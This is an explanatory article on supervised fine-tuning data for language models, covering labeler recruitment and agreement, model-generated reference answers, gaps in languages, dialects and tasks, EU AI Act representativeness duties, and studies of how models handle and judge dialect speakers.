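# Missing groups, labeler disagreement and single reference answers in supervised fine-tuning data

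## What is a supervised fine-tuning dataset, and where do its answers come from?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the stage of building a language model when developers train it on example answers. Each example pairs a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, with a reference response that the model learns to imitate. A dataset may hold ten thousand pairs or several million. People wrote the responses in the early datasets, but other language models now write most of them.

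A model trained this way inherits the faults of its examples. The pairs may leave out whole groups of people, dialects, languages and tasks. Labelers, the people who write, rate or classify training examples, may have answered the same kind of prompt in conflicting ways. And a prompt with several good answers usually comes with just one. All three faults come from how developers collect the pairs.

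### From base model to assistant

Supervised fine-tuning starts with a base model, which developers have pretrained on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model continues text fluently, but it does not reliably respond to a question with an answer. In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers pretrained two small models, one on English Wikipedia and one on text from PDF documents. Neither gave valid answers to multiple-choice questions, so the researchers had to fine-tune both on roughly 140,000 further examples to teach the answer format. However, the boundary between pretraining and fine-tuning can move. When the same researchers included instructions and answers in the pretraining text, their model needed no second stage.

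In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue training a model on prompts and reference responses. Training adjusts the model to make each token of the reference response more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss, cross-entropy, is high when the model gives the reference response a low probability.

Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning. Labelers compare two or more of the model's outputs and mark which is better, and developers use these comparisons to make the model more likely to produce the kind of output labelers prefer. In the classic version, developers first train a reward model to predict the labelers' preferences as a score. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is trained to make high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with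 an automatic check of the result.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described this sequence for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The Allen Institute for AI still followed the same order in *Olmo 3* (2025), using SFT first, then a direct form of preference training, and then reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

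### What one pair looks like

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a labeler working on Meta's Llama 2 wrote both the prompt and the response. The prompt asks for a poem to help the user remember the first ten elements of the periodic table, with one line for each element. The response begins "Hydrogen comes first as element number one" and ends with a mention of neon signs. Many other poems would have answered the prompt equally well, but the pair contains only this one.

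The response can be any text, so the same format also works for classification. For example, the prompt might be to classify a film review as positive or negative, with the single word "negative" as the reference response. Training raises the probability of the response's tokens, whether the response is one word or a poem. Labels are easier to check than poems because two labels can simply be compared for a match, while two poems will differ even if both are excellent. Free text is also more common than classification. When OpenAI's labelers sorted the customer prompts in the company's comparison data by use, 45.6% were for open-ended generation and 3.5% were for classification.

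### How labelers made an example

Someone first has to choose the prompts. When work on InstructGPT began, few customers were sending plain instructions to GPT-3, so OpenAI asked its labelers to invent prompts of three kinds: arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and tasks based on the uses people had listed when they applied for access. Labelers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the SFT training set, or 89%. The rest came from users of the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. These users weren't representative of the public either, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that it had started with its own employees.

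The guidelines given to labelers affect the content of answers as well as their style. OpenAI told the labelers of its training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Meta told the people writing for Llama 2 to put harmlessness first where a prompt could lead to problems. In a second example from Touvron and colleagues, the user asks for a brutal "roast" with swearing, and the reference response declines and recommends constructive feedback. Under OpenAI's instructions, a conscientious labeler could have written the roast. Guidelines also change during a project. Ouyang and colleagues amended theirs partly because some had proved confusing or inconsistent, so examples in one dataset may follow different rules.

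OpenAI screened candidates before hiring about 40 contractors. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the cutoff was 75% agreement with the researchers' own judgements. They also wrote responses to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded, with a cutoff of 6 out of 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI applied both cutoffs loosely.

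Meta's screening for Llama 2 was stricter. One of its four tests asked about sensitive topics and how to rank responses, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. Another required them to match the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. Tests like these reject careless workers, but they also reject careful workers who hold a different view of what a good answer is, and nobody can tell the two apart from the score.

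Nineteen of OpenAI's labelers answered a voluntary demographic survey. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents, and Americans 17%. About three quarters were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. These figures are rough because, with so few respondents, one person shifts a figure by about five percentage points.

A dataset can also have many contributors but get much of its data from a few of them. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web. Fifty-six contractors supplied its demonstrations and comparisons, but the five most active provided around half of the data. Their habits in phrasing and in judging when an answer was complete therefore carried about as much weight as those of the other 51 combined.

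The labeler then writes the response. A WebGPT demonstration took about fifteen minutes, including browsing. InstructGPT's demonstrations were mostly short, with a median of 18 tokens for prompts that labelers had invented and 39 for those from customers. The dataset contains one demonstration per prompt. OpenAI asked its labelers to infer what the user wanted and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. Nakano and colleagues gave a similar rule to some of the people who compared answers: if a question had a few reasonable readings, they should use the most likely one. Both rules are sensible when there are many questions to get through, but they also remove ambiguity from the data before any model is trained on it.

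The last step is review. At Meta, content managers read each response and approved it, edited it or sent it back with comments. They could correct spelling, structure and style, so a finished response reflects the tastes of its writer, its reviewer and whoever wrote the guidelines. Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 examples. It had set aside millions of examples from other sources and found that the smaller, more carefully checked collection gave better results. Data from different labeling vendors also led to models of markedly different quality.

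### How far labelers agree

Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), and that held-out labelers, who produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points). These rates measure how often two people who saw the same outputs chose the same one as better. They do not measure agreement on the written demonstrations used for SFT. Each prompt has only one demonstration, so agreement can't be measured, and two people writing independently would almost never produce the same text anyway.

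The held-out labelers had not taken the screening test, yet they agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened labelers did. This is evidence against screening being the reason for the level of agreement, though the two groups may not have judged the same material. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues measured 73% agreement between labelers and 74% between labelers and researchers. They counted half an agreement when one person called a tie and the other made a definite choice.

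Raw agreement of this kind is simply the share of cases in which two labelers give the same label. It looks better than it is, because two people who toss coins will also agree half the time. Chance-corrected measures subtract that share. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Take 73% agreement on a balanced two-way choice, where each option is right about half the time. Chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46. The labelers have covered a little under half of the distance from coin-tossing to perfect agreement. (OpenAI's labelers could also declare ties, so for InstructGPT this is an approximation.)

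The correction depends on how common each label is. Suppose two labelers sort comments into "acceptable" and "toxic", and each calls 80% acceptable. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on 68% of the comments (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). The same 73% agreement now gives a kappa of only (0.73 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.16.

Neither measure shows why people disagree. A kappa of 0.46 could come from careless labeling of a clear question or from real differences of opinion among careful labelers. The measures also don't show which training examples are in dispute. To save money, OpenAI had most of its comparisons labeled by only one contractor each, and Ouyang and colleagues note that repeated labels could have helped locate the disagreements.

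### When models write the answers

The case for hand-made datasets was already weakening in 2023. Touvron and colleagues compared human responses with their own fine-tuned model's outputs on 180 examples and found, to their surprise, that the model's were often as good. They concluded that labelers' time might be better spent comparing outputs. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) later surveyed the public documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The early reports describe how developers hired and screened labelers, but the later ones give few or no such details. Where developers disclose where their data came from, models generated most of it.

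In the usual method, developers keep the prompts, have an existing "teacher" model answer them, and train the new "student" model on the results. As *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) explains, the teacher's outputs serve as hard labels, which means that the student trains on them exactly as it would on human answers. If the teacher assigned similar probabilities to two answers, the student trains only on the one the teacher generated.

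*Olmo 3* documents such a dataset in unusual detail. Its reasoning version has about 2.27 million examples, roughly 180 times as many as InstructGPT's SFT set. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated most of the responses, and automatic filters replaced much of the reviewer's work. Some filters test correctness, for instance by running the code in a response. Others remove repetition, mentions of rival developers, or reasoning that reflects "Chinese political values". This last filter applies one judgement about values to the whole dataset, much as a line in the labelers' guidelines once did.

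The Olmo data include several responses, in some cases sixteen, to the same prompt in mathematics, science and programming. These responses mostly show different ways of reaching a result that someone can check. The everyday chat prompts each have only one response, even though several different answers might be right.

In the newest recipes, the teacher models change with each generation. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA generated reasoning examples with the Chinese models Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and refreshed its chat data with responses from newer Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models. Because developers reuse published datasets, a teacher's habits can also reach models whose makers never chose that teacher. *Motif 3* (2026), for example, describes SFT data built mainly from the published Nemotron datasets.

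The choice of teacher has measurable effects even when the questions stay the same. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained students on identical questions with answers from different teachers, then tested them on CL-bench, which measures how well a model uses material supplied in the prompt. The students scored between 19.7% and 22.8%, and the one trained on the strongest teacher's answers scored lowest. Reinforcement learning afterwards closed the gap between two of the students on CL-bench (24.5% and 24.6%), but they still scored 9.1% and 13.8% on a companion test that was less similar to the training material. These scores measure skill, not opinion or style, so they show only that the source of the answers affects the student's performance and that later training does not always remove the effect.

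### Three different faults

A dataset has missing coverage when it contains few or no examples of some kind of request that the model will receive in use. More than 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that the finished model could follow instructions in other languages but often replied in English, although they did not count how often. Machine-written data can also contain few examples in other languages. In the Olmo 3 dataset, the only multilingual collection supplies about 4% of the examples, while a single collection of mathematics problems supplies a third.

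Inconsistent labels are conflicting answers to the same question. For example, OpenAI tested its models on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and one test sentence reads "this film seems thirsty for reflection, itself taking on adolescent qualities". One labeler might call that negative and another positive, and a model trained on both labels would receive contradictory targets. The data look the same whether one labeler made an error, perhaps by misreading the instructions, or both read the sentence carefully and reached defensible views, which is known as human label variation.

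The third fault, giving a single answer where several are legitimate, can occur even when labelers agree. The refusal to roast the user is a clear, polite response that follows Meta's guidelines, and every labeler who passed the screening might have approved it. But a good-natured joke at the user's expense would also have been a fair answer, and the model can't learn that from this pair. Many prompts do have only one right answer, and a single reference response does no harm in those cases.

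A second labeler can expose an inconsistent label, but adding more labelers to read English prompts won't reveal a missing language. Fixing one fault can also worsen another. Meta required 80% agreement with its own criteria, which probably made its labels more consistent. The requirement also made people with a different idea of a good answer less likely to be allowed to write one.

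## Who and what is missing from the data, and how can anyone tell?

Judging a dataset's coverage requires knowing what it contains, who will use the model, and what they will use it for. A million English programming questions might work very well for a coding assistant at a London software firm but be of little use for a health advice line in Malawi.

A dataset can have gaps in who labels it, which languages it includes, which dialects of each language it includes, and which tasks it covers. It can cover one of these well and another badly. For example, it might contain 65 languages but have only one writer for some of them, or have hundreds of writers who all wrote math problems.

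### Large datasets with poor coverage

Collecting more examples from the same source leaves the proportions roughly as they were. If nobody at the source writes Kurdish, the dataset will have no Kurdish, however large it gets.

In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) examined two of the largest open SFT datasets, Tulu 3 (0.94 million examples) and SmolTalk (about 1.1 million). They had a language model tag each example by language, task and quality. English made up 95% of Tulu 3 and 99% of SmolTalk, leaving roughly 47,000 and 11,000 examples in all other languages combined.

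The English examples may also come from a narrow set of users. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) sorted the English prompts in WildChat by date, user group and place. WildChat is a collection of a million prompts from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to OpenAI's models. They compared samples of 1,000 prompts using MAUVE, a score that falls from 1 towards 0 as two collections of text overlap less. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average. Prompts from different places, such as California, Paris and Tokyo, scored 0.05, so they overlapped very little even though all were in English.

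The figures by location are somewhat uncertain because Seegmiller and Preum located users by IP address, and a few heavy users in one city could account for much of the difference. Even so, a developer who fine-tunes on logs from one region has little reason to assume that requests from another region will be similar.

### Sixty-five languages, written by hand

Aya is a large attempt to fill the language gap with human writing. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a year-long volunteer project that produced 204,114 pairs of prompts and responses in 65 languages. Fluent speakers wrote 138,844 of these pairs from scratch and produced the rest by editing existing pairs, some of which came from machine translation. Nearly 3,000 people in 119 countries registered to take part.

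The number of pairs varies widely between languages. Malagasy has 14,597 and Kurdish has 79, not far above the 50 that the organisers required to include a language. The median language had 15 labelers. In 12 languages, five or fewer people supplied every pair, and in Zulu and Sindhi a single volunteer supplied them all. A model trained on the Sindhi pairs learns from one person's choices about what to ask and how to answer.

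One misunderstanding can therefore affect a large part of a small language's data. Singh and colleagues found a contributor who had submitted 3,684 items in English, Somali and Standard Arabic that contained no instructions. This person had used an extract from a text as the prompt and the passage that followed it as the response.

The volunteers also differed from the populations whose languages they wrote in. More than two thirds of registered users were between 18 and 35, and 68.1% were men. Sign-in requirements can contribute to such skews and are easy to overlook. The project's website at first required people to sign in through Discord, a chat service. The organisers added Google accounts as an alternative after learning that people in some countries could not reach Discord or rarely used it.

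### Why translation adds a language but not its speakers

Aya contains 688 pairs in Chichewa, a language of Malawi, where fewer than 4% of people speak English. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) needed far more to build the Chichewa model they describe in *BYOL*, so they added about 360,000 pairs machine-translated into Chichewa, mostly from English. Their training data has more than 500 machine-translated pairs for every pair from Aya's Chichewa speakers. A count by language would still suggest good coverage, because around half of the 720,000 examples are in Chichewa.

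Prompts translated from English still ask for what English speakers wanted to know, because translation changes the words of a request but not its subject. Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *The Art of Asking* with a prompt about dishes for Thanksgiving. A plain German translation keeps the American holiday. When they replaced its name with "Erntedankfest", the German harvest festival, the model that wrote the responses listed German dishes instead of American ones. A further rewrite changed the occasion to Christmas, which matters more in Germany.

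They also tested whether such rewriting helps. They translated 10,000 English prompts into each of 12 European languages, had a language model rewrite them in several ways, and fine-tuned a small model on each version. One of the tests, Include44, uses questions from local school and professional exams. The table compares results on it with results on Global-MMLU, a set of general knowledge questions originally written in English.

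| Prompts used in fine-tuning | Include44 (local exams) | Global-MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Translated only | 47.0% | 52.5% |
| Rewritten to sound natural | 46.9% | 53.1% |
| Adapted to the local culture | 50.8% | 57.9% |
| Made more difficult | 51.2% | 54.5% |

Better phrasing alone made almost no difference. Cultural adaptation helped on both tests, but making prompts harder helped slightly more than cultural adaptation on the local exams, where one would expect local content to matter most. The results therefore support rewriting translated prompts, but they do not show that cultural content caused the improvement.

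Rewriting can turn Thanksgiving into Christmas, but every rewritten prompt still begins with something a person once asked in English. If Malawian farmers or patients have questions that nobody has asked in English, those questions will be missing from the translated data, and no score would reveal the gap.

### Dialects disappear inside language counts

There is less evidence on dialects than on languages because few people record dialect. Djuhera and colleagues tagged the language of each example but not its dialect, so the share of Indian, Nigerian or African American English within their figure of 95% English is unknown and could be close to zero.

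Aya's registration form asked which dialects people knew, and 6.6% of users named at least one. It is unclear why the other 93.4% named none. Some may speak only a standard variety, some may think of their own variety simply as "the language", and others may have skipped the question.

Quality control can also remove dialect from responses. Meta's reviewers could correct the spelling and style of responses for Llama 2, and a reviewer who doesn't know a dialect may mistake its grammar for an error. The finished dataset would then include the dialect speaker's response without the dialect, and a survey of the labelers would not reveal the loss.

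### Training tasks and everyday requests

Published datasets differ considerably in their mix of tasks. Djuhera and colleagues found that 36% of Tulu 3 was mathematics, 25% information seeking and 15% programming, while editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice together made up about 10%. In SmolTalk, those four conversational tasks made up around 30%, mathematics 23% and programming 13%.

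ChatGPT's users ask for a different mix. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises a study that sorted messages by purpose. Practical guidance made up about 29%, information seeking 24% and writing 24%. Only 4.2% concerned computer programming, less than a third of the share in either training set.

The two sets of categories do not match exactly. "Practical guidance" includes tutoring, which makes up roughly 10% of all messages and presumably includes some help with mathematics homework. Without tutoring, guidance and writing still account for about 43% of use, while the nearest equivalent categories make up 10% of Tulu 3 and 30% of SmolTalk. Information seeking has almost the same share in Tulu 3 as in ChatGPT messages.

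Such a mismatch is not always a fault. Developers may include many mathematics problems because the skill is hard to teach or they hope it improves reasoning in general, and a model may need few examples to learn to edit an email. ChatGPT messages are also an imperfect guide to all use, since programmers may work mostly in other tools. The comparison shows where a model might be weak, but only a test can establish that it is. An earlier comparison, *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (2023), found a similar gap between 94,145 samples of real conversations with GPT models and the standard tests researchers used at the time. When training data and tests both leave out everyday requests, a model's weakness at them can go unnoticed for a long time.

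Developers who know what they want a model to do can check the data before training. *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (2026) presents GoalCover, a method that breaks a broad goal into specific abilities and checks whether the dataset supports each one. For a medical assistant, this could reveal that the data have plenty of general clinical questions but too few on cardiology. The method checks only the abilities on the list, so a shortage of examples from patients who describe symptoms in dialect could go unnoticed if nobody thinks to list understanding them as an ability.

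### What audits of labelers have found

Most commercial fine-tuning data are private, so outsiders usually have to study what developers and researchers have written about their labelers. In the largest audit of this kind, *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) searched academic papers from the main language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2025. They found 1,603 papers that described 2,667 separate labeling tasks, and used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract up to 26 details about each task.

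To check the model, they coded 72 other tasks by hand and resolved their disagreements. The model's agreement with the resolved answers was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. Two people coding independently agreed at 0.59. The model's extraction is therefore about as reliable as one careful reader's, which is adequate for estimating overall rates but risky for judging any single paper.

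| Detail about the labeling task | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited labelers | 90.4% |
| Labelers' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items labeled | 86.0% |
| Labeling guidelines released | 34.1% |
| Labelers' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Labelers' training | 18.7% |

A reader can usually learn where the labelers came from, but not how well they knew the language they were judging. The high figures are also less reliable than they look. Recruitment and expertise were among the details on which the human coders agreed least, because papers describe them vaguely. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found the papers by searching for words such as "manual annotation", so their sample probably over-represents authors who take labeling seriously.

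Labelers' backgrounds matter especially for subjects such as hate speech and humour, but overall reporting was not consistently better in papers on these subjects. In 2022 the field's main association introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and labelers. Reporting was already improving and improved more slowly afterwards, so there is little sign that the checklist itself made a large difference.

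The best evidence about companies is a survey by Chalkidis, who searched five companies' public documents for answers to ten questions. One question was how each company hired, selected and prepared its labelers, including whether it tried to match particular demographics. The documents mostly describe the labeling format, such as whether people compared two responses or edited one. They contain much less about the labelers' training and backgrounds, or about how the companies chose the prompts. Most of this material concerns preference training, so even less is public about who writes SFT responses.

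Tests have similar gaps. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks, which together contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. Only 8 of the 51 reported labeler demographics such as geographic origin or education, and 17 reported labeler pay. If each language in each dataset is counted separately, 56% of the material was translated from English, 36% originated in the language itself, and the rest was partly adapted.

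The number of languages covered understates how unevenly they were tested. The ten best-resourced languages had tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 with the fewest resources typically had tests for one to three, often translation or sorting texts by sentiment. Uppadhyay and colleagues found almost no safety tests for these 160 languages. A developer could therefore train on translated prompts, test on translated questions and get a good score, even if no speaker of the language had chosen any of the prompts or questions.

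### Missing reports and missing people

An unreported detail is not evidence that a group was absent. Kunilovskaya and colleagues note this about their own results, since labelers may have had plenty of training even if a paper doesn't mention it. Aya's organisers published the age and gender of their volunteers, so anyone can see that women were underrepresented. A company that publishes nothing may have a better or worse balance, and auditing its documents wouldn't show which.

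Checking whether people are missing from the data requires a record of who labeled it and a description of the people who will use the model. The record should also show how much each person contributed. WebGPT had a handful of very active contractors, so a table that counted each person equally would have given a poor idea of whose answers the model learned.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that authors report the number of labelers, their recruitment, training, pay and language proficiency, and how many people labeled each item. For subjective tasks, they also recommend reporting age, gender, country and political orientation where relevant. They warn against pressing people for sensitive details when this is unnecessary or unsafe. This limits what documentation can achieve, because the groups a dataset most easily misses may include people with good reasons not to identify themselves.

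Documentation describes a gap after the fact. Recruitment by quota is meant to prevent one: the organisers decide in advance how many labelers they want from each group and keep recruiting until they have them. Simple arithmetic shows why chance is a poor substitute in a small team. Suppose that a group makes up 2% of the population and that a developer picks 40 labelers at random, about as many as worked on InstructGPT. The probability that none of them belongs to the group is

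0.98^40 ≈ 0.45.

Nearly half of such teams would have nobody from the group, even if selection were fair. Reserving three places would guarantee the group some members, but three people cannot represent the range of views among millions. A quota for people also does not control how much each of them writes. Aya set no quota for contributions, and Singh and colleagues cite this as one reason volunteers' activity varied so much. For Sindhi, a quota would have helped little unless the organisers had also found more Sindhi speakers with time to contribute.

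### Efforts to fill the gaps

On September 21, 2026, the Gates Foundation announced a coalition to improve AI in underrepresented languages. According to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026), its 60 partners include Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation. They aim to reach more than three billion people over five years, mainly by coordinating existing work. A secretariat will track what each partner has promised, but the partners were still deciding how to govern the coalition when it was announced.

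The foundation's example of the problem comes from Malawi. A model trained on unrepresentative language data could translate a pregnant woman's statement that her water has broken as saying that she has "thrown away water". More Chichewa text might prevent this if some of it comes from people who talk about childbirth in Chichewa. Text translated from English is unlikely to contain the expression.

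Some existing work also concerns dialects. Google has been funding Project Vaani, in which local partners aim to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India. Sampling by district should capture variation that a list of languages would miss, but people would still have to turn the recordings into pairs of prompts and responses for training. Consent is another difficulty. Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform, lets communities upload language data on their own terms, as an alternative to companies taking it from the web.

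### What European law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires representative data for high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring, education and access to credit. Training and testing data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. The data must have statistical properties that suit the people on whom the system will be used and, where relevant, reflect the place and setting of use. Developers must also examine the data for possible biases and identify gaps that would prevent compliance.

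The duty in Article 10 is close to coverage, since it requires the data to be judged against a use. That works better for a hiring tool than for a general assistant, whose users could be anyone. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A company that sells a general chat model therefore does not fall under Article 10 merely because its SFT data are mostly English. A company that turns the model into a system for ranking job applicants may well fall under it.

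The duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to standalone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems inside regulated products, according to Data Protection Report (2026). Developers who want to know whether their data neglect an ethnic or religious group may need personal information that privacy law protects. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment extends the legal basis for using such information to detect bias.

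The Act sets no numerical threshold for sufficiently representative data. European standards bodies are using the extra time to write technical standards on how developers can comply. Until those appear, a developer with 688 native examples in a language has to judge for itself whether they are enough.

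## What do models do with dialects, languages and tasks that the data leave out?

The web text in pretraining contains many dialects and languages that SFT data lack, so a gap in the SFT data doesn't necessarily make a model fail. When a model handles a dialect badly, it may misread the prompt, reply in the standard variety however the user writes, or rate the writer lower because of the dialect. These failures need separate tests, because a model can answer every question correctly and still reply in American English to a user who writes in Nigerian English.

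### Wrong answers to the same question

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, changed the grammar of test questions but not the answers. They took about 35,000 questions from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google), SciQ (science exams) and MMLU (57 subjects from accounting to religion). They used a rule-based program, Multi-VALUE, to rewrite the questions in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian, Singaporean and Southern English. For example, "She is always studying" becomes "She always be studying" in African American English.

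Three fairly small models answered both versions. Singaporean English caused some of the largest losses:

| Test and model | Accuracy, standard American English | Accuracy, Singaporean English | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, Gemma 2B | 71.3% | 66.5% | 16.7% |
| BoolQ, GPT-4o mini | 87.7% | 84.6% | 7.7% |
| SciQ, GPT-4o mini | 97.7% | 96.1% | 2.6% |
| MMLU, Gemma 2B | 34.1% | 34.1% | 21.6% |
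| MMLU, GPT-4o mini | 71.5% | 68.7% | 11.2% |

The last column makes the effect look larger than it is, because it counts the answers a model lost and ignores those it gained. Gemma lost a fifth of its correct MMLU answers but gained about as many on other questions. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. Many of Gemma's correct answers were probably lucky guesses that any rewording might have changed. GPT-4o mini's fall of 2.8 points on MMLU is better evidence that users get worse answers.

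GPT-4o mini appeared to lose 6.1 points on MMLU in Chicano English, more than in any other dialect, but the altered questions may simply have been harder. The program changed only 6,772 questions for Chicano English, and the comparison is with the model's standard score on all 11,672. Among questions that the model had first answered correctly, Chicano English caused the fewest errors of the six dialects.

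A few grammatical rules caused much of the lost accuracy. One uses "it" where standard English has "there", as in "it's a problem" for "there's a problem". Another drops "is" or "are" before a noun, and a third replaces "you" with "y'all". On questions where one of these rules applied, that rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the lost accuracy, and between 64% and 85% in the African American, Appalachian and Southern versions. Dropping "the" rarely mattered. Pan and colleagues suggest training on questions altered by a few high-impact rules, which could help speakers of several dialects at once, but they did not try it.

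Dialect text generated by rules is a rough substitute for what people write. Multi-VALUE overuses uncommon features to stress models, which could exaggerate the losses. But Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which text by speakers of African American English caused larger losses than Multi-VALUE's version.

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested eight models on about 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning that speakers of African American English had rewritten. All eight scored lower on the rewritten problems than on the originals. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reasoning step by step, fell from 91.1% to 88.0%. Its error rate therefore rose from 8.9% to 12.0%, so a speaker of African American English would get about a third more wrong answers. Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 4.4 points, while the 8-billion-parameter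 Qwen model lost 1.5.

Yang also compared dialect with random typing errors. Across nine smaller models, African American English lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Scrambling the capitalization, deleting 15% of the characters or translating the problem into another language lowered it by at most 1.2 points, so unfamiliar spelling alone does not explain the loss on African American English.

Dialect can also change how a model classifies tone. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses 17,479 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version produced by a Gemini model. Six instruction-tuned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters labeled the tweets as positive, negative or neutral. To exclude cases where translation had changed the meaning, the researchers had Gemini translate the standard version back into African American English and kept only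 tweets for which a model gave the original and the back-translation the same label. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of these remaining tweets still received a different label in standard English.

### Replies and edits in standard English

The same researchers tested whether the models continue a text in the dialect in which it began. They split each tweet into an opening and an ending, then compared the probabilities each model gave to the original ending and to a standard English version of it. Overall, all six models gave the standard ending a higher probability, whether the opening was in standard English or African American English. After the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six gave "I'm going to stay in my room" a higher probability than "Imma stay in my room".

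These probabilities are indirect evidence of correction. A spelling such as "Imma" is rare in most text, so a model will give it a low probability almost anywhere. Gemini also wrote the standard endings, and machine-written text may be easier for other models to predict.

The researchers therefore also showed the models both endings and asked which continued the text better. After openings in African American English, Microsoft's Phi-4 chose the standard ending 59.9% of the time. Gemma 3 was an exception and chose the dialect ending 63.4% of the time, while a DeepSeek model chose each ending about half the time after either kind of opening. In a separate test set of 2,000 pairs, however, every model, including Gemma, chose the dialect ending less than 44% of the time after a dialect opening. After standard openings, they chose the standard ending 75% to 89% of the time.

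To find which grammatical features trigger the preference, the researchers sorted the tweets into four groups:

- Sentence structure, especially negative concord, in which several negative words express one negation ("ain't nobody").
- Words placed before the verb, such as "done" in "she done finished".
- Auxiliary forms, such as "we was" and "finna".
- Markers of habitual or completed action, such as "be" in "he be working".

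The preference for standard English appeared with all four groups. It was strongest for sentence structure in every model, and words placed before the verb also had a fairly strong effect. Real tweets often combine several features, so this comparison isolates the effect of negative concord less cleanly than Pan and colleagues isolated single rules.

A preference for standard English matters most when a model edits what someone has written. SmarterArticles' *Kindly Do the Needful* (2026) reports on a study by Satyam Kumar Navneet, Joydeep Chandra and Yong Zhang, who examined 22,350 outputs from models rewriting Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. On average, the models removed 10.26% of the markers of the variety, such as politeness conventions and idioms. Mistral-7B removed 20.5% and Qwen3-8B 3.5%. This large difference between two models of similar size suggests that a rewriting tool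 does not have to remove so much. Users who ask for a more professional email presumably want some of these markers removed, but they may not realise which phrases the model will remove as unprofessional.

Whether an assistant should answer in the user's dialect is less clear. Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026), in *DialectLLM*, asked native linguists which grammatical features of their dialects a model should use in its own replies. Depending on the dialect, the linguists ruled out up to 90% of the features in a standard reference database. In a follow-up, speakers of six dialects preferred replies with only the approved features in about 81% of comparisons, and replies with the full range of users' features in about 4%. They disliked fillers such as "like" and forms such as "youse" from an assistant, even though they might use these themselves. This dislike did not extend to local spelling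 and vocabulary. For example, an Irish user who writes "hot press" for a linen closet can reasonably expect the model to understand the term and use it.

### Judging the speaker

Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University studied how models judge people by their dialect, in a paper that won a best paper award at the 2026 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. They adapted a 1960s method in which listeners rate recordings of one speaker saying the same thing in different accents. They wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing one meaning in standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin (Dalhousie News, *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?*, 2026).

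Abdullah and Orji then had ten open-weight models assess the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. They measured how strongly each model associated the writer with positive adjectives, such as "reliable" and "trustworthy", and negative ones, such as "shady" and "unstable". They found that the models attached different stereotypes to different dialects.

Comparing Nigerian Standard English with Nigerian Pidgin helps to separate race from prestige. If a model rates African American English below standard American English, either could be the reason. The two Nigerian varieties come from the same country, but the standard one has more prestige, so a difference in their ratings would be hard to explain by race.

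The study's more than 500,000 scores are not independent, because they all come from the same 260 groups of sentences. The 260 groups, four varieties, ten models and three housing situations make 31,200 combinations, and the study presumably reached the higher total by rating each combination on several adjectives. The results therefore depend on how well the 260 groups represent the four varieties.

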